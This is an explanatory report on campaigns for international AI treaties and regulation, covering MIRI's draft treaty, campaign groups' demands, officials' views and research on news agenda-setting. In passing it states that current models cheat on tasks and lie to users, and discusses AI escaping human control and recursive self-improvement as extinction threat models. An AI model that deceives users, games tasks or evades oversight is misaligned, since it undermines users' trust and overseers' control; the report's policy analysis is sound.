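# Advocacy for AI treaties and regulation: how campaigns try to move officials, journalists and citizens

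## What AI treaty campaigns ask for

AI treaty campaigns try to persuade governments to ban or halt the development of the most powerful AI, usually through a binding agreement between states. Their central claim is that a future AI system could kill everyone. The campaigns grew after 2023, when hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nonprofit groups run the campaigns, which target legislators, ministers, journalists and voters.

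The campaigns focus on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at almost every mental task. Several AI companies openly aim to build it. Campaigners define it differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of the campaign group ControlAI, defines it as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. Many studies use the wider term existential risk, which also covers other permanent catastrophes.

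*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Engineers do not write an AI's behaviour line by line. An automated training process adjusts billions of numerical weights until the system performs well, and nobody can read a goal off those weights or put a chosen goal in. Current models already cheat on tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. If a company built a system that surpassed people at everything, and its goals did not include human survival, it might kill people on purpose, for instance to stop them from making a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something else, and nobody would get a second attempt. On this view, a treaty is justified even without certainty, because many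 experts put the chance of extinction near 10%, and no regulator would accept odds remotely like that from a nuclear plant.

### Four demands that people confuse

The best-known proposal to ban superintelligence is conditional. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls for a prohibition "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, whereas a permanent ban would stay in force whatever researchers later learned about controlling superintelligence. Bloomberg Law covered the launch on 22 October 2025 under the headline *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to the Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, posted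 by Hardin (2026). Supporters also blur the distinction. A guest commentator at RUSI, a British defence think tank, recommends preventing superintelligence "outright" but cites the conditional FLI text as the call to sign.

A pause would be temporary, but it would cover more than a ban on superintelligence. It would stop work on the most advanced AI of any kind, including systems well short of superintelligence, so it would affect companies immediately. A ban on superintelligence alone might leave every current project untouched, depending on where legislators drew the line. A slowdown is a milder option. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, researchers at AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted a slowdown to be possible, but did not ask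 anyone to slow down yet.

A treaty could contain a ban, a pause or something narrower. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (September 2025) covers a letter that sought an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. It did not ask for a general ban on superintelligence. A country can also legislate alone, as the sponsors of bills to ban superintelligence in Britain and the United States propose.

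Ordinary regulation lets AI development continue under rules, such as tests before release, reports of serious incidents and protection for employees who warn of dangers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, advocates this kind of regulation. ARI's *Our Priorities* includes a stronger federal centre for AI standards and a "Right to Warn" for staff at the leading developers.

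One group may make several of these demands at once. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for AI Action Plan* calls for both a moratorium on AI that could escape human control and mandatory reporting of security incidents. These demands are consistent enough, but combining them makes support hard to count, since a senator who votes for incident reporting has not endorsed a moratorium. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, the website of a 2026 petition led by YouTube creators, gives a single polling figure for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence together, so readers can't tell how many people want only one of them.

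### Who asks for what

Five groups come up again and again, and their demands differ more than their warnings do.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has studied advanced AI for over two decades, now asks for an urgent international pause on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence everywhere. In Canada, its *Campaign Statement* asks the government to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime for this ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the group's head, Miotti (2026), urged states not to wait for another warning shot. PauseAI, a protest movement active in more than 15 countries, wants a worldwide halt to frontier development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control, according to its *Theory of Change*. Its British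 branch wants an international agency to regulate that pause and enforce it through the supply of AI chips, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

FLI has recently become more specific. In *Statement*, its president, Aguirre (2026), called on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, bar non-compliant companies from its market, and halt the most dangerous capabilities. He singled out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

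The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, seems to have changed what it asks for the most. In 2025 its advocacy affiliate, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, promoted a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*. American leadership in AI was among the aims. In autumn 2026 the Center promised to deliver the Team Human signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The signed text calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

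### The MIRI draft agreement

Most of these demands can be stated in one sentence. The November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues contains the full text of a fifteen-article treaty and is the best source on what a halt would involve.

They define superintelligence as any AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so they add a presumption: unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. In practice, then, the prohibition falls on computing power. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the quantity that matters is the total number of operations in a training run:

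- above 10^24, states would forbid the run;
- between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve it in advance, on site;
- below 10^22, anyone could go ahead.

The treaty would cap further training of models that predate it at 10^23 operations, though people could keep using those models. The limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. PauseAI (2024) had proposed restrictions starting at 10^25, ten times MIRI's threshold for outright prohibition.

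A cap on computing alone would become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 operations, the size at which monitoring begins, would match what a run of 10^24 can do today in a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100). The draft would therefore also have states ban some research, including work on better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but say they see no way to avoid it.

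Verification would start with the chips, which are expensive, specialised and made in very few factories. Within 120 days, each state would bring every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s into declared facilities. (The H100 is an AI chip from Nvidia; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The threshold follows from the training limits, since sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed reach 10^22 operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show what the declared chips were doing, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. Research leaves less to count, so the draft relies on auditors inside high-risk organisations, intelligence services, whistleblowers to whom states would offer asylum, and interviews with scientists.

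The scheme has weaknesses. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100, and the limit is 16. The voting rules are another weakness. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires consensus on an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country run its own verification of the other, and both promise not to obstruct satellites and other remote surveillance.

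Treaty members would normally begin with measures such as sanctions against a state that cheated or never joined. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb its data centres, and members would agree not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters as it left and could still be a target afterwards.

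Scher and colleagues state that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They also list the agreement's drawbacks: it would forgo benefits of AI, give up the American lead, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the paper in conference proceedings the following July, the abstract still included the statement about political will. Two months later at the United Nations, as Aguirre recounts, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. MIRI's researchers propose starting with less demanding steps, such as transparency measures, and adding the rest as concern grows.

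Waiting could make a treaty harder to enforce. The draft regulates the training of new models far more closely than the use of existing ones because, in August 2025, existing AIs did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. By July 2026, recursive self-improvement was a central concern of the company researchers whose letter Fortune covered. If existing models can contribute substantially, inspectors would also have to monitor what running models do, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder and more invasive.

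### The conditional treaty of 2024

An older proposal would have delayed the halt until AI came too close to escaping human control. The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed this Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME in late 2024, noting that many people considered a global pause politically unpalatable. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would promise to stop potentially unsafe training once public AI safety institutes judged that this point had been reached. Even then, a laboratory could proceed if it showed a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002%, the figure the Observatory gave for nuclear reactors. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) developed the idea into a computing threshold, compulsory audits above it, and a network of safety institutes with authority to pause development.

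A conditional treaty is attractive because governments could sign it without giving up anything they currently have. Its weakness is the trigger, and the Observatory granted that the question of how close is too close would stay difficult. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities, and that states must act before such a model exists, because afterwards they would have to control its every use. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects waiting on the ground that the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". In 2024 the Observatory put all existing AI far below the danger level, while in September 2026 Aguirre declared that the companies had "already lost control of their products". Those judgements concern different generations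 of models, so both could be right. But under a conditional treaty, some institute would have to decide whether AI had reached the danger level, under heavy commercial and diplomatic pressure, before any developer had to stop.

### From a worried public to a treaty

If the will is missing, campaigners have to create it. MIRI's researchers believe that it would follow once people, world leaders among them, understood the risk. PauseAI describes its mission as building a worldwide constituency strong enough to generate "sufficient political will". Team Human tells its visitors that "governments won't act without seeing how much the public cares". Put together, these statements imply a chain of effects:

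1. People hear that AI could cause extinction.
2. They believe it.
3. They rank it high among their concerns.
4. They press their representatives.
5. Officials act.
6. States agree with one another.

Besides taking the long route, ControlAI's staff meet legislators directly to explain the risk and ask for action. This can work even where few voters have heard of superintelligence, but it still depends on the last two links in the chain.

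Any link can fail even if the earlier ones hold. A voter may believe the warning but choose a candidate on the price of food, and a legislator may sign a statement and do nothing further. If each of the six links had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about a quarter of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). These odds are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones. PauseAI believes the trouble comes late in the chain. It considers experts and the public largely persuaded already, and names the race between companies and between countries as one of the main obstacles.

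In political science, framing means presenting a subject through one aspect of it. A campaigner can frame an AI bill as being about extinction, jobs or child safety. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, as distinct from which side they favour. Someone can tell a pollster that superintelligence should be illegal and never think of it again. The third link is about this kind of low-salience support.

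Researchers often test whether a message changes minds with a survey experiment, in which they show different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare the answers. Random choice makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in answers larger than chance would produce comes from the text. This method suits the early links, especially belief, but answering a survey commits the respondent to nothing. In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign a real action and measure real behaviour afterwards. For example, they might have constituents write to a randomly chosen half of a legislature's members, then compare how the two halves vote. This can test the fourth and fifth links. Researchers can't test the sixth link by experiment because they can't assign treaties to states at random, so the evidence has to come from the record of past negotiations.

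## The tasks set for officials, journalists and citizens

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Most of the book argues that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The closing chapter gives separate advice to people in government, journalists and everyone else on how to help prevent that. The campaign groups divide the work along similar lines, though they disagree about which job matters most.

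### The advice in the book

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly want heads of government to signal that they are open to an AI treaty, which they guess is the step that comes before signing one. They don't ask any country to stop AI research alone. They hope, as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, that enough major powers will express willingness for each to see that it could halt without losing its position. Such a signal commits a government to nothing until others join. Their book gives two early examples, both from October 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, acknowledged the risks of superintelligence, and a Chinese document on international governance called for AI to remain under human control. Yudkowsky and Soares count the second as a weak signal.

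Campaigners ask legislators to raise the danger with colleagues and prepare the ground for treaties. They refer politicians who feel isolated to polls, such as one from 2025 in which 60% of British voters supported laws against creating superintelligence. They ask politicians who doubt the whole argument only to make it possible to stop AI development later. A register of large chip clusters would presumably help, because a government that knew where the chips were could impose a halt faster.

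The book's closing chapter urges journalists to give the subject the gravity it deserves and to look beyond the easy story that technology executives are drumming up hype. In a September 2025 interview with Soares for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, the interviewer suggested that more people dismiss the companies' talk as PR or "a narrative for investors" than take it seriously. Soares replied that MIRI had been working on the problem since before many of the companies existed, and that some of their founders had ignored its advice. This is a fair answer to the charge that the companies invented the danger as marketing, though it doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

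Citizens can write to their representatives, vote, march and talk to people. Alexander sums this up as normal politics, with "no royal road". Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask readers to give up AI tools, because people who refuse them might fall behind those who don't.

### Instructions from the campaign groups

PauseAI's *Take action* has the longest list of tasks. Anyone can hand out flyers, sign petitions, join a protest or email a politician. PauseAI calls emails "completely overpowered", a gaming term for a move whose effect is far greater than the effort it takes. The task it ranks highest is for persuasive people to convince one person in their government to prepare for the international AI safety summit and work towards a global pause. Persuasive people can also approach journalists, online influencers and their own employers. PauseAI wants politicians to form coalitions with other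 countries, set up a committee on AI risk, and invite or subpoena the heads of AI laboratories to say when they expect disasters. Lawyers can draft policy, and PauseAI asks people who work in AI to drop any idea that would speed up its development. It also suggests that most newcomers to alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, switch to campaigning, because it thinks a new research career would start too late to help.

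PauseAI tells its supporters to be bold, leave out caveats until someone asks, and publish quickly instead of polishing. MIRI's *Take Action*, from around 2024, is more cautious. It told supporters to admit how uncertain the future of AI is, ask others what they believe, and avoid manipulation because it would probably backfire. The two sets of advice are compatible in principle, but a volunteer who follows PauseAI's will sound more certain than one who follows MIRI's.

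ControlAI relies more on other organisations. Its *How to Help* sets out a plan to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then convince policymakers in key countries to adopt them. ControlAI considers the first step largely done, so it asks organisations to copy its method for the second, which is to identify the officials most relevant to AI policy, contact them, make the case, and hand over a policy brief for their country. Once an organisation has contacted more than five officials, ControlAI will schedule a call and offer advice. It asks much less of individuals. Sending a message to a lawmaker takes one to three minutes with the tools in ControlAI's *How You Can Help*, and people with five minutes a week can sign up for MicroCommit, which gives them small tasks.

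In 2024, MIRI's primary call to action was to start conversations. It reasoned that awareness can't save the world by itself but seems to be a precursor to a strong response. It also thought a large coalition would be more useful than a small, passionate one, and warned that the issue could become a partisan fight. MIRI now asks supporters to urge their representatives to push for an international pause, and to pledge to join a march in Washington that will happen only if 100,000 others pledge too.

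The Center for AI Safety asks for the least. Visitors to its *Reach Your Officials About AI* page choose the issues they care about, and the Center drafts a matching message and sends it to their representatives. Its *Take Action on AI* page describes the aim as "responsible AI development and regulation". Because the messages cover different issues, support for a treaty is hard to count, but the Center can recruit people who worry mainly about something other than extinction.

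| Who gives the advice | Officials | Journalists | Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Signal openness to a treaty; raise the danger with colleagues | Investigate the danger and treat it as serious | Write to representatives, vote, march, talk |
| PauseAI | Prepare for summits, form coalitions, question laboratory heads | Write about AI safety, once campaigners have approached them | Email politicians, protest, hand out flyers, sign petitions |
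| ControlAI | Promote and implement its policy brief | – | Inform friends and family; email, write to or call lawmakers |
| MIRI | Push for an international pause | – | Contact representatives; pledge to march |
| Center for AI Safety | Support responsible development and regulation | – | Send a drafted message on chosen topics |

The dashes mean a group's general instructions include no task for journalists. These groups presumably leave dealing with the press to their own staff.

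### Why officials might need cover

Only governments can negotiate a treaty, so all these efforts end with officials. But a minister who talks publicly about extinction risks looking gullible and losing influence on other issues if colleagues and newspapers regard the subject as science fiction. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman went on to talk about jobs. Neither man discussed the threat to human existence that the quotation plainly described.

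Citizens can make it less risky for officials to speak up. Letters from constituents put pressure on a legislator, who might lose votes by ignoring many of them. They also let the legislator present the subject as one that voters raised. MIRI expects policymakers to respond much more readily when experts and the public both express serious concern. Journalists can also reduce the risk, because regular, sober coverage would let an official mention superintelligence without seeming odd. Officials would also learn from it what other officials think.

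Yudkowsky and Soares write that a surprising number of elected officials have told them that they see the danger but can't say so for fear of the repercussions. They add that it would be silly if almost no decision-maker wanted to die of this but each thought they were alone. Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold a view but each assumes the others don't. Suppose a parliament has 100 worried members, and each will speak once ten colleagues have done so. Nobody goes first, so outsiders see no worried members. If a campaign gets ten of them to sign a public statement, the other ninety can follow. More facts about AI wouldn't help, because the members already believe the warning and only need to know that their colleagues do too.

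ControlAI instead tells supporters that most politicians don't know that AI poses an extinction risk. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree, since they name lack of understanding as the major obstacle in *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on their book's website. Both accounts could be true if a few officials are worried but silent and many more have never considered the question. ControlAI uses briefings, which help with ignorance, and public lists of names, which help with silence. It reports that it has briefed over 200 parliamentarians and won the support of more than 110 British lawmakers. Those figures can't show which problem was bigger, because a lawmaker who signs after a briefing may have changed their mind or may only have been waiting for others to sign.

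### Evidence on what officials think

The direct evidence that officials worry privately comes mostly from campaigners. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares recalls dinners where other guests brought up AI-assisted terrorism. A sitting elected official answered that he was more urgently worried about AIs that improve themselves, become superintelligent and kill everyone, and that such AIs were possible within three years. Soares tells the story to support speaking plainly about extinction. He doesn't name the official, so readers can't check whether he has said the same in public. Officials who have dinner with people worried about AI are probably not typical, and some may say what the other guests want to hear.

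Soares also quotes praise for the book from seven people who used to work in or advise government or the armed forces, including Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Fiona Hill, a former senior director at the National Security Council. The absence of serving officials fits the idea that they feel unable to speak, but they seldom endorse books of any kind. Not all seven accept the book's thesis. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, was sceptical that AI's current path leads to extinction, though he favoured prudent steps against the worst case.

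Some officials do speak in public. At a House hearing in 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI "should be released until we know it's safe", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental tasks.) Yudkowsky and Soares have collected more than a dozen such statements by American politicians of both parties, but the statements vary. One speaker calls superintelligence among the largest existential threats of the day, another allows that AGI may be decades away or impossible, and a third mostly objects to a ten-year bar on state AI laws. Some outspoken politicians were also concerned long before the campaigns. Representative Brad Sherman, who held up Yudkowsky and Soares's book at a congressional hearing and recommended it, had given a speech on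 the subject in 2007.

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a more systematic analysis from January 2026, used the AI model Claude to search for public remarks by members of Congress and found roughly twenty who took AGI seriously. For 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, Claude found no substantial quotes about AI at all. They may be frightened, indifferent or busy with something else. Awareness of AGI showed no obvious partisan split. Three of the members most concerned with safety have some technical background, including Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist. This slightly supports the view that lack of understanding is the obstacle, although three people are too few to show much.

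*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report that Rep. Min's office posted, covers an informal House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026 at which members of both parties shared their anxieties about AI. The reporter thought that the talk "took a turn toward the existential". One member was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots, another asked about pornographic images of real people, and a third feared that an AI might refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers take lethal action. Legislators who worry about AI aren't necessarily worried about extinction, and the third member had nearly the opposite concern, that AI would be too reluctant to allow lethal force.

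Surveys avoid some of these problems because respondents don't choose the subject and needn't defend their answers in public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) summarises a survey of American national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired flag officers. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. This is probably the best evidence that some people close to power are concerned. But the full report, *AI and the Future of National Security*, draws on only 111 respondents, the Future of Life Institute supported the project, and a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction.

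The survey evidence on legislators themselves is thinner. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov poll of British MPs, found that 44% were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt that they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. That fits ignorance better than hidden fear, but the poll is over three years old and predates most of the campaigning. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of the aides polled wanted AI regulated by a combination of federal and state rules. A similar poll could test the claim about silent officials directly by asking legislators whether they worry about extinction, and then what share of their colleagues they think do. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the share who worry should be well above the share that legislators estimate.

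Campaigners attribute policymakers' silence to fear, but other observers think policymakers dismiss the risk. Brookings, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that policymakers tend to treat existential concerns as "overblown and speculative", and that they had moved away from the subject at that year's AI summit in Paris. It welcomed the shift for the time being because it wanted most effort to go to more urgent risks. By July 2026 Fortune described many political leaders as increasingly fearful about AI, and quoted one London politician, Berger, on the "far more existential risk" of the race to superintelligence. That September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, still called Senator Bernie Sanders "one of the few lawmakers sounding the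 alarm". If many legislators had only been waiting until it felt safe to speak, an insider's warning might have prompted some of them to do so. This is a weak test, however, because the article appeared within days of the resignation. The evidence so far points to a vocal minority and some silent sympathisers, though how many is unknown.

### Incentives and feasibility

Alexander recommends the book, but he thinks its final part dwells on the wrong problem. Yudkowsky and Soares spend many pages on how inspectors would monitor chips, which reminds him of socialists debating which jobs they will have in the commune after the revolution. He never doubted that major powers could run a decent arms control regime once they had agreed on one, because they have done it before. He wanted to know how to get them to agree, and he found that part "glossed over". The advice to spread the word and do normal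 politics would suit almost any cause, and it doesn't explain why a government that profits from AI would give it up.

The authors admit part of this. Soares describes the two of them as nerds well outside their comfort zone in writing a popular book, and writes, "We don't claim to have expertise on effective politicking." He adds that the officials in Washington who agree with them lack the power to solve the problem unless many more join in, at home and abroad. The closing chapter is therefore best read as the plan of two people who have thought hard about AI and much less about how treaties come about. Alexander calls the book a shot in the dark but still thinks it could work. He argues that Americans already dislike AI and that the right book might turn that scattered hostility into a movement.

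The request for a signal answers the incentive problem, but only for some leaders. Suppose a leader's rival has agreed to halt. Let *p* be the leader's estimate of the chance that building superintelligence ends in catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does, and *g* the gain from being the only country to have it if all goes well. Halting too is worth 0, and building alone is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*, so the leader prefers to halt when *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *L*). If the leader considers the catastrophe ten times as bad as sole possession is good, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. When a leader's estimate is above the threshold, learning that the rival is willing to halt can change the decision. If the rival is building anyway, halting looks pointless because the leader would give up the gains and still face much of the danger.

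A leader below the line sees a rival's willingness to halt as a chance to get ahead. A signal can't change that. The only remedy is to persuade the leader that *p* is higher, which is why the book puts so much effort into the danger itself. But a legislator can accept that very powerful AI is coming and still think *p* is low. *What Washington Says About AGI* lists two Republicans, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri, who take AGI seriously and worry only about losing the race to China. Campaigners who convince such legislators that superintelligence is close, but not that nobody could control it, may give them another reason to hurry.

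## How campaigns win news coverage and what coverage changes

ControlAI can brief a few hundred legislators in person, but a campaign that wants to reach everyone else needs news coverage. Editors look for something that has just happened, and extinction risk is an ongoing condition, so campaigners need to tie it to events. These can be an accident with an AI system, a resignation, a book, a film, or a bill such as the one from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

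An open letter is probably the easiest event for a campaign to create, and its news value depends largely on who signs. Bloomberg Law's headline on the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement put Prince Harry ahead of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI.

Groups also comment on events that others organize. A reporter covering a summit needs reactions before the deadline, and may quote a group that has a statement ready. Aguirre published a statement the day after AI executives addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026. He welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions.

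Warnings about AI seem to attract the most attention when the person giving them has something to lose. Editors are more surprised to hear that AI is dangerous from someone whose salary depends on building it than from a campaigner.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew news coverage. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported his warning that the industry had not internalised the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Five days later, AFP's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) mentioned the "furore" over his resignation as background to a story about the United Nations.

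On 23 September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, spoke to the UN Security Council. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that Amodei said AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said "we could lose control of the future to AI". Both asked countries to set safeguards to stop AI from becoming too powerful to control. Altman was blunter than at the 2023 Senate hearing, where he had talked about jobs instead. Safeguards could still mean much less than the halt that MIRI wants.

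Borenstein writes for the Associated Press, a wire service whose stories other outlets republish, so a single event he covers can reach readers campaigners might never meet. His report ran in the Winnipeg Free Press, and the wire story also appeared on a US network's website as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). A local news site in Salina, Kansas, carried a short version, Associated Press' *AI company leaders warn UN of risk to humanity* (2026).

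The Salina version also reported that an official had told staff in the State Department bureau that deals with the UN to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents. The instruction followed President Trump's attempt to rebrand the technology in his speech to the General Assembly. It was unclear whether other bureaus would follow. If the usage spreads, it could hurt the campaigns, because a proposal to prohibit superintelligence would sound like a proposal to prohibit all AI.

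It is hard to tell how much the September warnings changed coverage overall. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites several studies that found a sharp increase in news about AI in recent years. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted articles by the kind of risk they discussed and found that the mix varied by country, except for privacy and security. Both papers came out before the warnings, and a rise in AI news could be mostly about product launches and share prices.

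The evidence on the tone of coverage is mostly impressions. Tani (2025) wrote in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, published in December, that a dark portrait of the AI industry had become common in the media. He linked the wariness to stories about harms that AI had already caused, so concern about extinction may have had little to do with the darker tone. A monthly count of articles that mention extinction, from 2023 onwards, would show whether the September warnings had a lasting effect on coverage.

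### Does coverage set the agenda?

Agenda-setting is the idea that the news influences which subjects people consider important, whether or not it changes their opinions about them. In a 1972 study, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues of the 1968 presidential election. The voters' ranking of the issues closely matched how much coverage each had received. But editors also choose stories they think readers care about, so the match doesn't show whether coverage shaped the voters' priorities or followed them.

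To separate the two, researchers would have to decide at random what the news covers, which editors don't normally allow. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) spent years negotiating with American outlets to get as close to this as they could. They recruited 48 outlets, most of them small. Of these, 33 took part in the main experiment, including The Nation, Ms. Magazine and High Country News.

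The researchers picked a broad policy area from a list of eleven, including immigration, climate, jobs and abortion. A "pack" of two to five outlets volunteered, agreed on a specific subject within that area, and wrote about one article each. The researchers then chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected little other news on the topic, and flipped a coin to decide in which week the pack would publish its articles, usually on the Tuesday. In the other week, the outlets carried on as usual. Because the choice was random, a surprise event was equally likely to fall in either week.

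King and colleagues repeated this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016. Packs published an average of 10.66 articles in the policy area per treatment week and 7.72 per control week, so the experiment tested the effect of about three extra articles. As the outcome, the researchers counted posts about the whole policy area in the complete stream of public tweets.

On the first day, posts rose by 19.4%, or about 4,400. The effect then shrank and was close to zero by the sixth day. Over the week, Americans wrote 13,166 extra posts. The study's best-known figure, a 62.7% increase, compares these extra posts with one day's normal volume. Compared with the normal volume for all six days, the increase was 10.4% (62.7 ÷ 6 ≈ 10.4). Axios' *How news can drive our conversations* (2017) reported the lower figure, rounded to 10%.

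The number of separate authors rose by 23.9% on the first day, so new people had joined in. The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans, for men and women, and in every region. The balance of opinion also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the position the articles took. Supporters and opponents both posted more, but the increase was larger among supporters. People who already agreed may simply have started posting, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind.

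These estimates are imprecise. Each experiment was so expensive that King and colleagues stopped once the results passed the usual test of statistical significance, which tends to make an effect look somewhat larger than it is. They note that a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to about twice the estimate, with most of the probability near the middle. The articles' subjects drew an estimated 26,720 extra page views, about two for every extra post, which is puzzling because few readers of an article go on to post about its topic. The count of views is probably too low, and many people must have been responding to other posts rather than to the articles.

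The result is encouraging for AI campaigns because just three articles in small magazines measurably changed what people discussed across the country. The experiment can't show whether the effect weakens with repetition, but if it doesn't, about 150 extra articles a year would keep discussion roughly 10% above normal. Bigger outlets might have a larger effect. King and colleagues found that discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% for a day after a New York Times story on fracking and drinking water, although this case wasn't randomised.

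The experiment gives only limited evidence about AI coverage. AI was not among the eleven policy areas, and the outlets already had readers who cared about the subjects they covered. The researchers chose quiet weeks, so the result doesn't show how much one more article would have added during the September furore. Only about 570 of the extra posts were about the articles' specific subjects, and the rest were about the wider policy area. An article about extinction might likewise prompt posts about other AI topics, such as chatbots and homework. The experiment measured tweets, not whether anyone ranked the issue higher when voting or whether any official acted.

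A later experiment suggests that news changes people's factual beliefs more easily than the policies they want. For *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, and about 15,000 of its readers. Volunteers browsed what looked like the normal home page, where the researchers had placed either a true story or a false version of it. Of those who saw a true report that crime had fallen, 68.5% said it had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw a false report that it had risen. Yet the stories had almost no effect on how safe readers felt or which policies they favoured. Experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap showed the same pattern.

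Similarly, readers could learn that two chief executives had warned the Security Council about AI, remember it correctly, and be no more supportive of a treaty. But attitudes were unlikely to change in the German test, because readers saw one short item and answered straight away, and the policy question often had little to do with the story. After the crime report, for example, the researchers asked whether to allow facial recognition in public places. A report that a technology could kill everyone is much more relevant to whether to ban it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have tested headlines about extinction directly.

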